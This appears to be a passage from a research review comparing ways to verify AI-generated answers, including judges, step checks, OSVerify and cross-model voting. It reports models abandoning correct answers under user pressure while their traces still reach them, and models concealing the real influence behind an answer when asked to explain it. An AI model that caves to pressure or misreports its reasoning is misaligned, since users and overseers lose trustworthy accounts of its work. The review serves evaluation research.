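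Palod and colleagues describe traces as persuasive but not informative, though by these figures most of the extra answers people accepted were correct. Another group, which read arguments both for and against each answer, accepted 68% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. It would be worth testing whether arguments on both sides help model judges too.

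### Judges that reason for themselves

Tu's judges had to reply at once, which may have made them depend more on the trace. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, also tested judges that could reason first. They gave three small commercial models 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, with or without the solver's explanation as a user would see it, excluding any hidden thinking. The table shows how often the judges were right.

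| What the judge saw | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Answer and explanation | 84.8% | 90.8% |

The 55.0% is low partly because the researchers chose answers on which immediate, answer-only verdicts were right about half the time, so the other three figures are more useful. Judges did about as well by reasoning for themselves as by reading the solver's explanation. They did best with both, but that advantage is uncertain because the test used only 40 answers. Nineteen students who judged the same material were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it.

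Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the explanations and scored each version by how often it led judges to the right verdict, giving equal weight to correct and wrong answers and to easy and hard cases. Dividing the explanation into numbered steps, simplifying it and making it more formal each lowered the score on school mathematics for all three solvers. Comparing the solution with other samples and marking the points where they disagreed raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on both mathematics sets.

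That method did not work consistently on factual questions. Having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and adding its objections to the text consistently improved results, by 0.026 to 0.086. The judges apparently needed new evidence about the answer, which a clearer version of the same argument did not supply.

### Aletheia's separate verifier

A judge has to see the reasoning in a proof, because the proof is the answer. But a system can still hide the thinking that came before the finished proof, and Google DeepMind's mathematics research agent, Aletheia, hides it from its judge. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia's three parts: a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which use a Gemini model.

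*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a system in which a generator writes a candidate solution and a verifier examines it. The verifier can approve the solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes, or send the problem back to the generator for a new attempt. The process ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

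Feng and colleagues chose this design after noticing that when they separated a model's final output from its thinking and added suitable prompts, the model could recognize flaws it had overlooked during generation. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long trace may lend misleading support to a wrong solution, making it seem more probable. They tested neither explanation, though the second fits what happened when Tu's judges read DeepSeek's traces.

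Aletheia did better than Deep Think, Google's system for extended reasoning, when both used the same base model. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored with any amount of computation tested. Aletheia had also solved 13 problems from a database of Paul Erdős's questions. Deep Think solved 8 of those 13, using about twice as much computation.

The Erdős comparison favours Aletheia because the researchers selected problems it had already solved. Aletheia also has a reviser, different prompts and, for research problems, web search. The results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the thinking.

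The verifier also approved many wrong solutions. In December 2025 Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open and returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically valid but misread the problem, often in a way that made it trivial, and only 13 answered the intended question. The share of wrong solutions that the verifier caught is unknown because nobody graded the solutions it rejected.

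Newer base models did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. Two runs produced 12 solutions, and most of the experts considered nine of them correct. One of the failures contained what *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls a highly concealed, fatal error, and another was based on a misreading of the question. A verifier built on the same model as the generator may misread a question in the same way, and hiding the generator's thinking from it would not prevent that.

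### Choosing what to show

Hiding the trace is probably best when the judge can evaluate the answer without it, especially if the solver is at least as capable as the judge. In that case, the judge should reason before giving its verdict. Gorbett and Jana found that on school mathematics, a second model's uncertainty about the final answer was about as useful as its uncertainty about the whole solution, so hiding the trace may lose little information.

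Showing the reasoning makes more sense when an answer depends on steps that the judge could not easily reconstruct. It can also help a strong judge when a missed error would do much more harm than a false alarm. However, many users can show only part of the reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give them summaries of their models' traces.

A trace can also reveal that the solver's answer does not match its reasoning, which a judge that sees only the answer cannot detect. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured Qwen3-32B to change its answers. In one test, the trace still reached the correct option in about half of the cases where the model first gave in.

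Users can also ask for both verdicts in separate sessions and compare them. Tu and colleagues did not test a combined rule, but their figures allow a rough estimate for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to Natural Questions. Rejecting an answer if either verdict was negative would have caught 59% of the errors, compared with 50% for answer-only judging and 14% for judging with the trace. The false alarm rate would have been between 16% and 20%, compared with 16% for answer-only judging. For Claude, the same rule would have caught almost no more errors than judging with the trace alone.

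If the judge rejects an answer shown alone but accepts it with the trace, the change of verdict does not show whether the trace supplied a missing step or merely persuaded the judge. Of the answers on which Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in this way, at least 90% were wrong on Natural Questions, while 88% were correct on school mathematics. Most of that gap comes from the difference in the solver's accuracy on the two sets.

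Zhu and colleagues come closest to directly testing the method of comparing the verdicts. Their answer-only judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while the judges that saw the explanation replied immediately, so the two conditions differ in more than what the judge saw. The table shows how often an answer-only rejection became an acceptance when the judge saw the explanation, on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions.

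| Solver | Rejections of wrong answers reversed | Rejections of correct answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu3.1-8B | 17% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 93% |

When the solver was Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, the judge was about three times as likely to reverse its rejection of a correct answer as of a wrong one, so a reversal was some evidence that the answer was right. When the solver was DeepSeek-V3, the judge reversed most of its rejections after seeing the explanation, whether the answer was correct or wrong, so a reversal was much weaker evidence.

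If the judge accepts the answer alone but rejects it with the trace, it may have found a specific faulty step. The user can ask it to name the step and then check that step separately. If the judge rejects the answer alone but accepts it with the trace, it makes sense to look for evidence that does not come from the solver.

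## Checking the reasoning trace itself

A user who doubts one step of a trace can check that step in a new session. If the user checks every step in its own session, the model judging them doesn't see the conversation or the full argument, whose fluency can lead it to accept a wrong answer. A user can also give the trace to another model and see what answer it reaches, or compare the trace's conclusion with the solver's stated answer.

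### One step at a time

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 15 pens. Thirty pens are broken, and the shop sells the rest in packs of five at €4 a pack. A solver calculates the shop's revenue in four steps and answers €112. For each step, the judge receives only the facts the step needs and decides whether the step follows from them.

| Step | Facts the judge receives | Claim in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
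| 1 | 12 boxes with 15 pens each | 12 × 15 = 180 pens | Follows |
| 2 | 180 pens, 30 of them broken | 180 − 30 = 140 good pens | Does not follow |
| 3 | 140 good pens, packs of five | 140 / 5 = 28 packs | Follows |
| 4 | 28 packs at €4 each | 28 × 4 = €112 | Follows |

Step 2 is the first bad step. There are 150 good pens, which make 30 packs and bring in €120. Steps 3 and 4 pass because each is correct for the number it starts from, so the solver only needs to fix the subtraction and recalculate the later steps.

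Now suppose the solver leaves out the broken pens and calculates 180 pens, 36 packs and €144. Each step follows from its premises, so a judge that is given them one at a time will pass all three. Limiting the premises can also cause false alarms, since a correct step looks unsupported if the judge isn't given a fact it depends on.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, therefore give the judge more context. The judge is given the problem and the whole solution, but checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone. On solutions to competition problems, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, this method reached an F1 of 83.4% for detecting flawed solutions, up from 75.9% when each solution was judged as a whole.

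False alarms add up over a long trace. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound trace of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At f = 2%, the chance is 8% for four steps and 23% for thirteen.

### Locating planted errors

Real judges raise far more false alarms than that. *C2-Faith*, from March 2026, used 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had marked every step correct. The median solution had 13 steps. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones.

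In one test, the judge saw a single step with everything before it and decided whether the step followed. In the other, it read the whole trace and gave the number of the first bad step. The researchers also ran both tests on the original solutions to measure the false alarm rates.

| Judge | Catch rate, one step | False alarm rate, one step | Catch rate, whole trace | False alarm rate, whole trace | Exact step found |
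|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

All three judges were much better at assessing a step they had been pointed to than at searching a whole trace. o4-mini's results correspond to an AUROC of 0.91 for single steps and 0.77 for whole traces. When the judges flagged a trace, they named a step within two places of the planted error 76% to 81% of the time. On average they pointed slightly too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

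Running the single-step test on every step would not solve the problem. At o4-mini's false alarm rate of 10.4%, a sound trace of 13 steps would get at least one flag 76% of the time if errors on different steps were independent. That is worse than the 40.4% for reading the whole trace at once. A step-by-step check therefore needs some way to confirm its flags.

The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. The researchers deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, which set the reference ratings and could see the deleted steps, gave an average of 2.2. The size of this gap is uncertain because the reference ratings come from a model and some of the deleted steps may have been easy to fill in. But the judges' ratings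 also correlated only weakly with the reference ratings across solutions (0.33 at most).

### Expanding each step of a proof

One way to expose a missing step is to make the judge write it out. In June 2026, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* introduced a method that does this for proofs:

1. An AI agent splits the proof into small steps and marks each one as open.
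2. It expands an open step into a more detailed derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route.
3. It lists what the derivation uses, separating statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and trivial background facts. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source.
4. It marks the step as verified if nothing is missing. To mark the step as flawed, it has to name a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem.
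5. It examines each reported flaw again and reopens the step if the flaw is only a matter of wording or convention.

The agent accepts the proof only if it verifies every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts. It is not allowed to repair a step with a different argument, which guards against the gap-filling that Naik's team saw in judges of proofs.

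The test used 21 AI-written proofs for problems from FirstProof, the research-level problem set that Aletheia was also run on. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the judge also identified an incorrect step. The table gives averages over three runs. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
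|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 8 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Codex, expanding each step | 10 | 3 | 18 |

Expanding the steps caught every flawed proof, including one by Aletheia that the other three methods accepted. Reading one sentence at a time gave the same number of correct verdicts, because it missed one flawed proof but rejected one fewer valid proof. Because the experiment used so few proofs, it supports checking in small pieces better than it supports the extra work of expanding the steps.

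The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. One treated a group as linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. When the agent also received the reference solution, it accepted the proof.

A much simpler check did even better. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when the prompt asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". The paper notes that Gemini's training may have included public discussions of these problems. Even so, the result is a reason to try a simple prompt before building an elaborate system.

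### One agent to propose errors and another to confirm them

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) introduces OSVerify, which makes confirmation a separate task. It is designed for research problems, where valid solutions are rare and experts have time to read only a few candidates. The aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting hardly any valid ones.

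An agent called the proposer looks for possible errors. It reads the whole solution, then its two halves, then its quarters, so it examines up to seven pieces. It always sees the full text, because sound reasoning can look unsupported when read in isolation. For each suspected error, the proposer identifies the claim and explains why it might invalidate the solution.

A second agent, the validator, receives the problem, the solution and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each suspected error, and the score of the solution is

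S = max_e p_e,

where p_e is the share of the 16 verdicts that call error e serious. If the proposer suggests three errors and the validator calls them serious 2, 13 and 5 times, the score is 13/16, or 0.81. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

OSVerify's design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one, which the *C2-Faith* results also suggest. With gpt-oss-120b, the AUROC on research-level proofs was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging suspected errors. These are different tasks, so the second figure doesn't show that OSVerify as a whole reaches 0.90.

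The table shows catch rates when each method may reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level ones. Voting judges the whole solution 16 times and uses the share of rejections as the score.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
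| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that the judge rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept everything.

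Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid, and both methods reject exactly 5% of the valid ones. At the FirstProof-Eval rates for gpt-oss-120b, experts would receive 95 valid solutions with either method, but they would also have to read 577 invalid ones with voting and 378 with OSVerify.

These catch rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose each threshold using the same valid solutions on which they measured the false alarm rate, whereas a user would have to set it on other problems. FirstProof-Eval also has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows just one false alarm. On Putnam100, the valid solutions are official ones and the invalid ones come from AI models. A validator trained on similar material may have learned to recognize the difference in style, which could explain why training helped so much more on Putnam100 than on FirstProof-Eval.

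OSVerify also can't reject a solution for an error that the proposer never suggests. The training brought no gain on Hard2Verify because the validator was already confirming nearly all the errors that the proposer could find. When both agents use the solver's model, they may miss the same errors as the solver. A different model or another error-finding method can replace the proposer. For example, when Nie's team added the validator to a check based on debate between models, the catch rate on Hard2Verify rose from 78.8% to 84.6% at the same 5% limit.

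OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found no error in the draft, but OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested a fix. Liu helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the proof. These successes also don't show how many errors the system misses.

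### Giving the trace to another model

A user can show a second model the trace and ask it to answer the question rather than judge the trace. If this model, the receiver, reaches a different answer, the trace may be unclear or contain a gap. Experiments from 2026 show that a matching answer often doesn't confirm the reasoning.

In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave reasoning traces from four solver models to seven receiver models and told the receivers to use that reasoning. The receivers reached the solver's answer, right or wrong, on 96.6% of school mathematics questions and 80.5% of common-sense questions.

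In the example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, suppose that a receiver reproduces 96.6% of both the correct and the wrong answers. It will disagree with about 27 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, and 80% of the answers it agrees with will still be correct. Agreement on a correct answer is also hard to interpret because the receiver may have known the answer already. Agreement on a wrong answer is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it suggests that the receiver followed the flawed reasoning.

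Aggarwal and colleagues also had the solvers plant a subtle but fatal error in their own traces. Given these traces, receivers gave wrong answers to 49.2% of the school mathematics questions and 29.9% of the common-sense questions they had answered correctly alone. A larger receiver was not necessarily safer, since the rate on school mathematics was 36% for Llama-3.1-70B but 27% for Phi-4, which is a fifth of the size. Some of the wrong answers may be due to confusion, because annotators judged about a quarter of the altered traces they checked to be incoherent.

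Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, investigated what receivers take from a trace. They cut each trace into ten parts and gave the receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on. The receivers had to answer at once in one version of the experiment and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

On AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, receivers that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the trace. In cases where the solver and eventually the receiver were right, 94.5% of the receivers' first correct answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the trace. When receivers could continue the reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the number appeared. Copying explains fewer of the correct answers on MMLU-Pro, where receivers could often answer from their own knowledge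 and 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace gave the answer.

The team then tested whether agreement among receivers could show that a partial trace was sufficient. The table gives the AIME results for four receivers that answered at once.

| When to stop | Accuracy compared with the solver | Share of the trace used | Agreements after the correct answer had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
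| First time all four agree | −11.9 points | 68% | 67% |
| Same agreement at two cuts in a row | +1.5 points | 82% | 92% |

Lasting agreement was more reliable largely because it usually came after the trace had given the answer. The rule is useful for stopping a solver early to save computation, but it has little value as a check because the resulting answers were hardly more accurate than the solver's own.

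A more informative test is to cut the trace before its answer first appears and have several receivers finish the reasoning separately. If they all reach the solver's answer, that is some evidence for the steps they worked out themselves, but not for the part they were given. In the pens example, any receiver that starts from 140 good pens without rechecking that number will arrive at €112.

### Comparing the trace with the stated answer

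A trace can also end with one answer while the solver states another. In an example from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (May 2026), Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C for a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question in a new trace that ended with C again, but its reply gave D.

The researchers put each question to the model and then challenged its answer eight times, for instance by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong option. Another run of Qwen3-32B read each reasoning trace, without the question or the answer key, to identify its conclusion. The researchers then looked at the first time the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

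The trace still ended with the correct option in 34 of 67 such cases on general-knowledge questions and in 20 of 40 on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning switched off, the explanation in the reply supported the correct option in only 13% and 15% of cases, but the model also gave in more than twice as often. On school mathematics problems, the trace still had the right answer in 8 of 25 cases. The last line of a calculation is usually the answer, so the trace and the reply are less likely to differ.

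Comparing the trace's conclusion with the final answer would therefore have caught about half of these wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions. The comparison seems dependable, since GPT-4o found the same conclusion in 86 of 100 mismatched traces, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different conclusion in one. The catch rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where nobody is pressing the model to change its answer and most wrong answers come from traces that reach the same wrong conclusion.

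A mismatch does not show which answer is right. The researchers tried rewriting the stated answer to match the trace whenever the two differed. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and spoiled 56%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points on those questions and by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro. The researchers attribute the harm to traces that mention both the correct option and the one the user had pushed. Some of it may also come from cases in which the trace was wrong and the stated answer right, since the rule changed those answers too. It is safer to treat a mismatch as a warning and ask the question again in a fresh context.

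### When the trace does not explain the answer

All these checks examine the solver's written reasoning, which may not be what produced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias, corrected their own mistakes silently, or ignored their written reasoning when answering. A judge could find every step of such a trace sound and still miss the reason for a wrong answer.

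Their own experiment shows that traces do influence answers. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought into the trace giving a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Without the insertion, the models included the obvious choice more than 99% of the time. When a plausible reason was inserted, DeepSeek-R1 included it 44% of the time, Qwen3-8B 14% and Qwen3-235B 7%.

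The researchers then asked the models why they had left it out. DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason 35% of the time, Qwen3-8B 14% and Qwen3-235B 71%. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to 5%, 1% and 18%. Most of the other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. A user who wants to know how a model reached an answer should therefore read the original trace, if available, rather than rely on the model's later explanation.

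The opposite case, a right answer with unsound reasoning, is common on hard mathematics problems. Guo and colleagues gave 146 competition problems to DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The final answer was right on 117 of them, but mathematics graduate students found the reasoning sound on only 58. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning. In some of the solutions, the model had found a pattern in a few examples and guessed that it always held.

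All 58 sound solutions had the right answer. A perfect judge of reasoning that rejected every unsound solution would have caught all 29 wrong answers, but it would also have rejected 59 of the 117 right ones, a false alarm rate of 50%. For a user who needs only the final number, a flawed step is therefore a reason to recalculate the answer rather than discard it.

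## The methods compared at equal cost, and combined

Every check described so far uses extra calls to a model, and extra calls of any kind tend to find more errors. Suppose one review catches 40% of the errors in a document, and an independent second review catches 40% of the remaining 60%. Together they catch 64%. If the second reviewer is a different model, some or all of the gain may come from having a second review rather than from changing the model. A fair test therefore compares the mixed pair with two reviews by the same model.

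In a small fact-checking test by Song, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0% of 43 known errors, while GPT-5.4 alone found 76.7%. But the pair reviewed each article six times and GPT-5.4 alone reviewed it three times, so the extra nine points may have nothing to do with using two models. Song therefore calls the result descriptive.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, since some calls are much longer than others. Some researchers instead match the number of tokens, or the amount of computation, which also depends on the model's size.

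### One review from each of two models

Song's main experiment, from October 2026, matched the number of calls. It reused the 30 documents with 150 planted errors and the four ways of having Claude Opus 4.6 review its own work. Song added OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers. Each of these reviewed every document three times with the original request and three times without it. In total, there were ten conditions and 900 review sessions. Song excluded 14 failed calls and the suspect run mentioned earlier.

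| Reviewer | What it saw | Catch rate | Correct findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Document and request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Document only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Document only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Document only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Document only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Document and request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
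| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Document and request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Flash did no better than Claude. When shown the request, Flash had the lowest catch rate of all ten conditions, although the few problems it reported matched planted errors more often than any other reviewer's. A cheap model from another developer is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer than the model that wrote the document.

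Song then compared pairs of reviews, using the first run of the document-only conditions. Claude matched 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together matched 64 (42.7%). The difference is significant, but the mixed pair may have matched more errors simply because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer, since one GPT-5.4 review matched as many as two Claude reviews.

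Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a better test of whether variety helps. On the 29 documents where every call worked, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.1 to 10.3 percentage points, so variety may help a little or not at all. The first run was also favourable. Across all runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.

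Out of 150 errors, there were 65 that both Claude and GPT-5.4 missed. If their misses had been independent, we would expect about 150 × (94/150) × (86/150) = 54 such errors, so the two models seem to have trouble with some of the same errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors.

### How much the findings overlap

Song measures overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of errors that both reviewers found divided by the number that at least one found. For the pair above, it is 35/85, or 41.2%. The average overlap across all runs was 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, 52.2% between two Claude reviews and 59.3% between two GPT-5.4 reviews. Changing the model therefore gave somewhat more varied findings than repeating the review with the same model.

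A low overlap can also mean that one reviewer found far fewer errors than the other. If one finds 60 errors and the other finds 20, the index cannot exceed a third, even if all 20 are among the 60. This may partly explain why Claude and Flash overlapped by only 36.5%.

Changing the instructions also changes the findings. Song had three models audit two software libraries for security problems, each in the roles of attacker, defender and architect. Findings overlapped by 22.8% on average between roles played by the same model, and by 15.2% between different models in the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real flaws, so the low overlap could also come from reviewers inventing different problems.

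### Code, documents and unfamiliar tools

The best choice of reviewer seemed to depend on the material. The table shows F1 for each kind of document.

| Material | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Pro, document only | GPT-5.4, document only | GPT-5.4, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.6% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

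On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, but only because a larger share of its findings matched planted errors (46.9%, against 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors, 40.0% against 36.7%. Some unmatched findings may be real flaws that nobody planted, so the result on code is weak evidence for using the same model. Each kind of material has only ten documents, and Song did not test these differences for significance.

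Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Song used keywords to classify 187 of their 1,995 unmatched findings as mistakes of this kind. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged tools or features connected with the model that wrote the document as non-existent. A model can easily make this mistake about a tool released after its training data was collected. A user can usually settle such a flag by looking up the tool's documentation.

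One author ran the whole experiment and did not check the automatic matching by hand. The matching program can credit a finding that points to the right line but describes a different problem. Each outside reviewer differs from Claude in both strength and origin, so the design cannot separate the effects of the two. The errors were planted, not made by the model itself.

Song also repeated the comparison on public data from another set of model errors, with reviewers from early 2024. The mixed pair's catch rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of two reviews by the same model, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Mixing raised the catch rate for GPT-4's errors and lowered it for Llama 2's, and the false alarm rate moved in the same direction each time. This looks more like a change in how strict the reviews were than a gain from variety.

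### More samples or a judge

Someone with only one model can use extra calls to attempt the question again or to judge the attempts already made. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared these two uses on mathematics problems with small Qwen2.5 models. For each of seven methods, Mirzaei counted every token the model generated, including its critiques, and compared the result with a majority vote among as many samples as the model could generate with the same number of tokens.

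None of the methods reliably beat the vote in any of 36 comparisons, and in ten they did reliably worse. In all ten, the model either criticized and rewrote its answer or picked one of its own samples as the best. Reflexion has the model label its answer as correct or incorrect, and retries only if the label is "incorrect". The smallest model labeled every answer "correct", so it never retried.

Mirzaei also had the models choose among eight samples and compared their choices with the most common answer among the same eight. Since both methods used the same samples, any difference in the results must come from how the answer was chosen.

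| Model | Problems | Model chooses | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | School mathematics | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Competition mathematics | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | School mathematics | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | Competition mathematics | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | School mathematics | 90.7% | 92.7% |
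| 7 billion parameters | Competition mathematics | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The gap is no longer significant at 7 billion parameters, so larger models might choose at least as well as a vote does. But at that size, the two rewriting methods were still 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote that used the same amount of compute.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied much larger budgets. If a model writes S solutions and judges each one V times, the cost is proportional to

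C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a judgment relative to a solution. In their main experiment, judgments could be twice as long as solutions and each solution received 32 of them. One judged solution then costs as much as 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 unjudged ones.

Judging matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, so it looked very efficient when the computation used for judging was ignored. Once the researchers included that computation, judging needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, judging matched voting at four times the computation and gained 2.5% at 16 times.

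Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions in the main experiment, so only judging could benefit from more compute after that. Judging also helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. This makes sense because a good judge can pick out a correct answer that appears in too few samples to win a vote.

Checking the steps of an answer takes even more computation. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of justified steps and has judges examine each one. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the system generated about 8.5 times as many tokens per question as an ordinary attempt, so the researchers compared it with agreement among eight samples.

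| Method | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the steps | 35% | 87.6% |
| Agreement among 8 samples | 35% | 82.9% |
| Agreement among 30 samples | 41% | 92.7% |

The 4.8-point advantage over eight samples could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5. Thirty samples did better than the step checker on both measures, but used 1.57 times as many tokens, including input tokens. The system also withheld many answers for reasons unrelated to errors. In a separate run with a weaker setup, 52 of 88 completed questions never reached a judge because the system could not turn the answer into valid steps.

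In these three studies, the solver and the judge were mostly the same model. The results support sampling over self-judging when the budget is small, but they are weaker evidence about using a judge from another model family.

### Several models or several samples

For a fixed number of calls, comparing answers from different models can work better than resampling one model. Liu found that one answer from each of four models beat a vote among 32 samples from one model. Liu also found that agreement among samples can be the better calibrated measure of confidence, even when the models' joint answer is more accurate, which is a reason to resample first and then consult another model.

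*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) allowed up to five forecasts per question and tested every way of dividing them among several models. The best division never gave all the forecasts to one model. With five forecasts, it used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting.

Rosales and Miret (2025), however, found in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* that majority voting on yes-or-no questions gave better results when one model answered several wordings of a question than when several models answered it. Groups of different models usually scored between their best and worst members. Weak models can outvote a strong one, so combining different models is most useful when they have similar ability.

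Combining judges can also help less than it seems to. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) combined two judges that read whole answers with the step-checking system that Gupta's team later tested. All three checked answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers accept | 67 | 97.0% |
| At least two accept | 109 | 93.6% |
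| At least one accepts | 140 | 89.3% |
| Best single checker | 105 | 93.3% |

The fairest comparison is between rules that accept about the same number of answers. In that comparison, the majority vote of three checkers was only 0.3 points better than the best single checker.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

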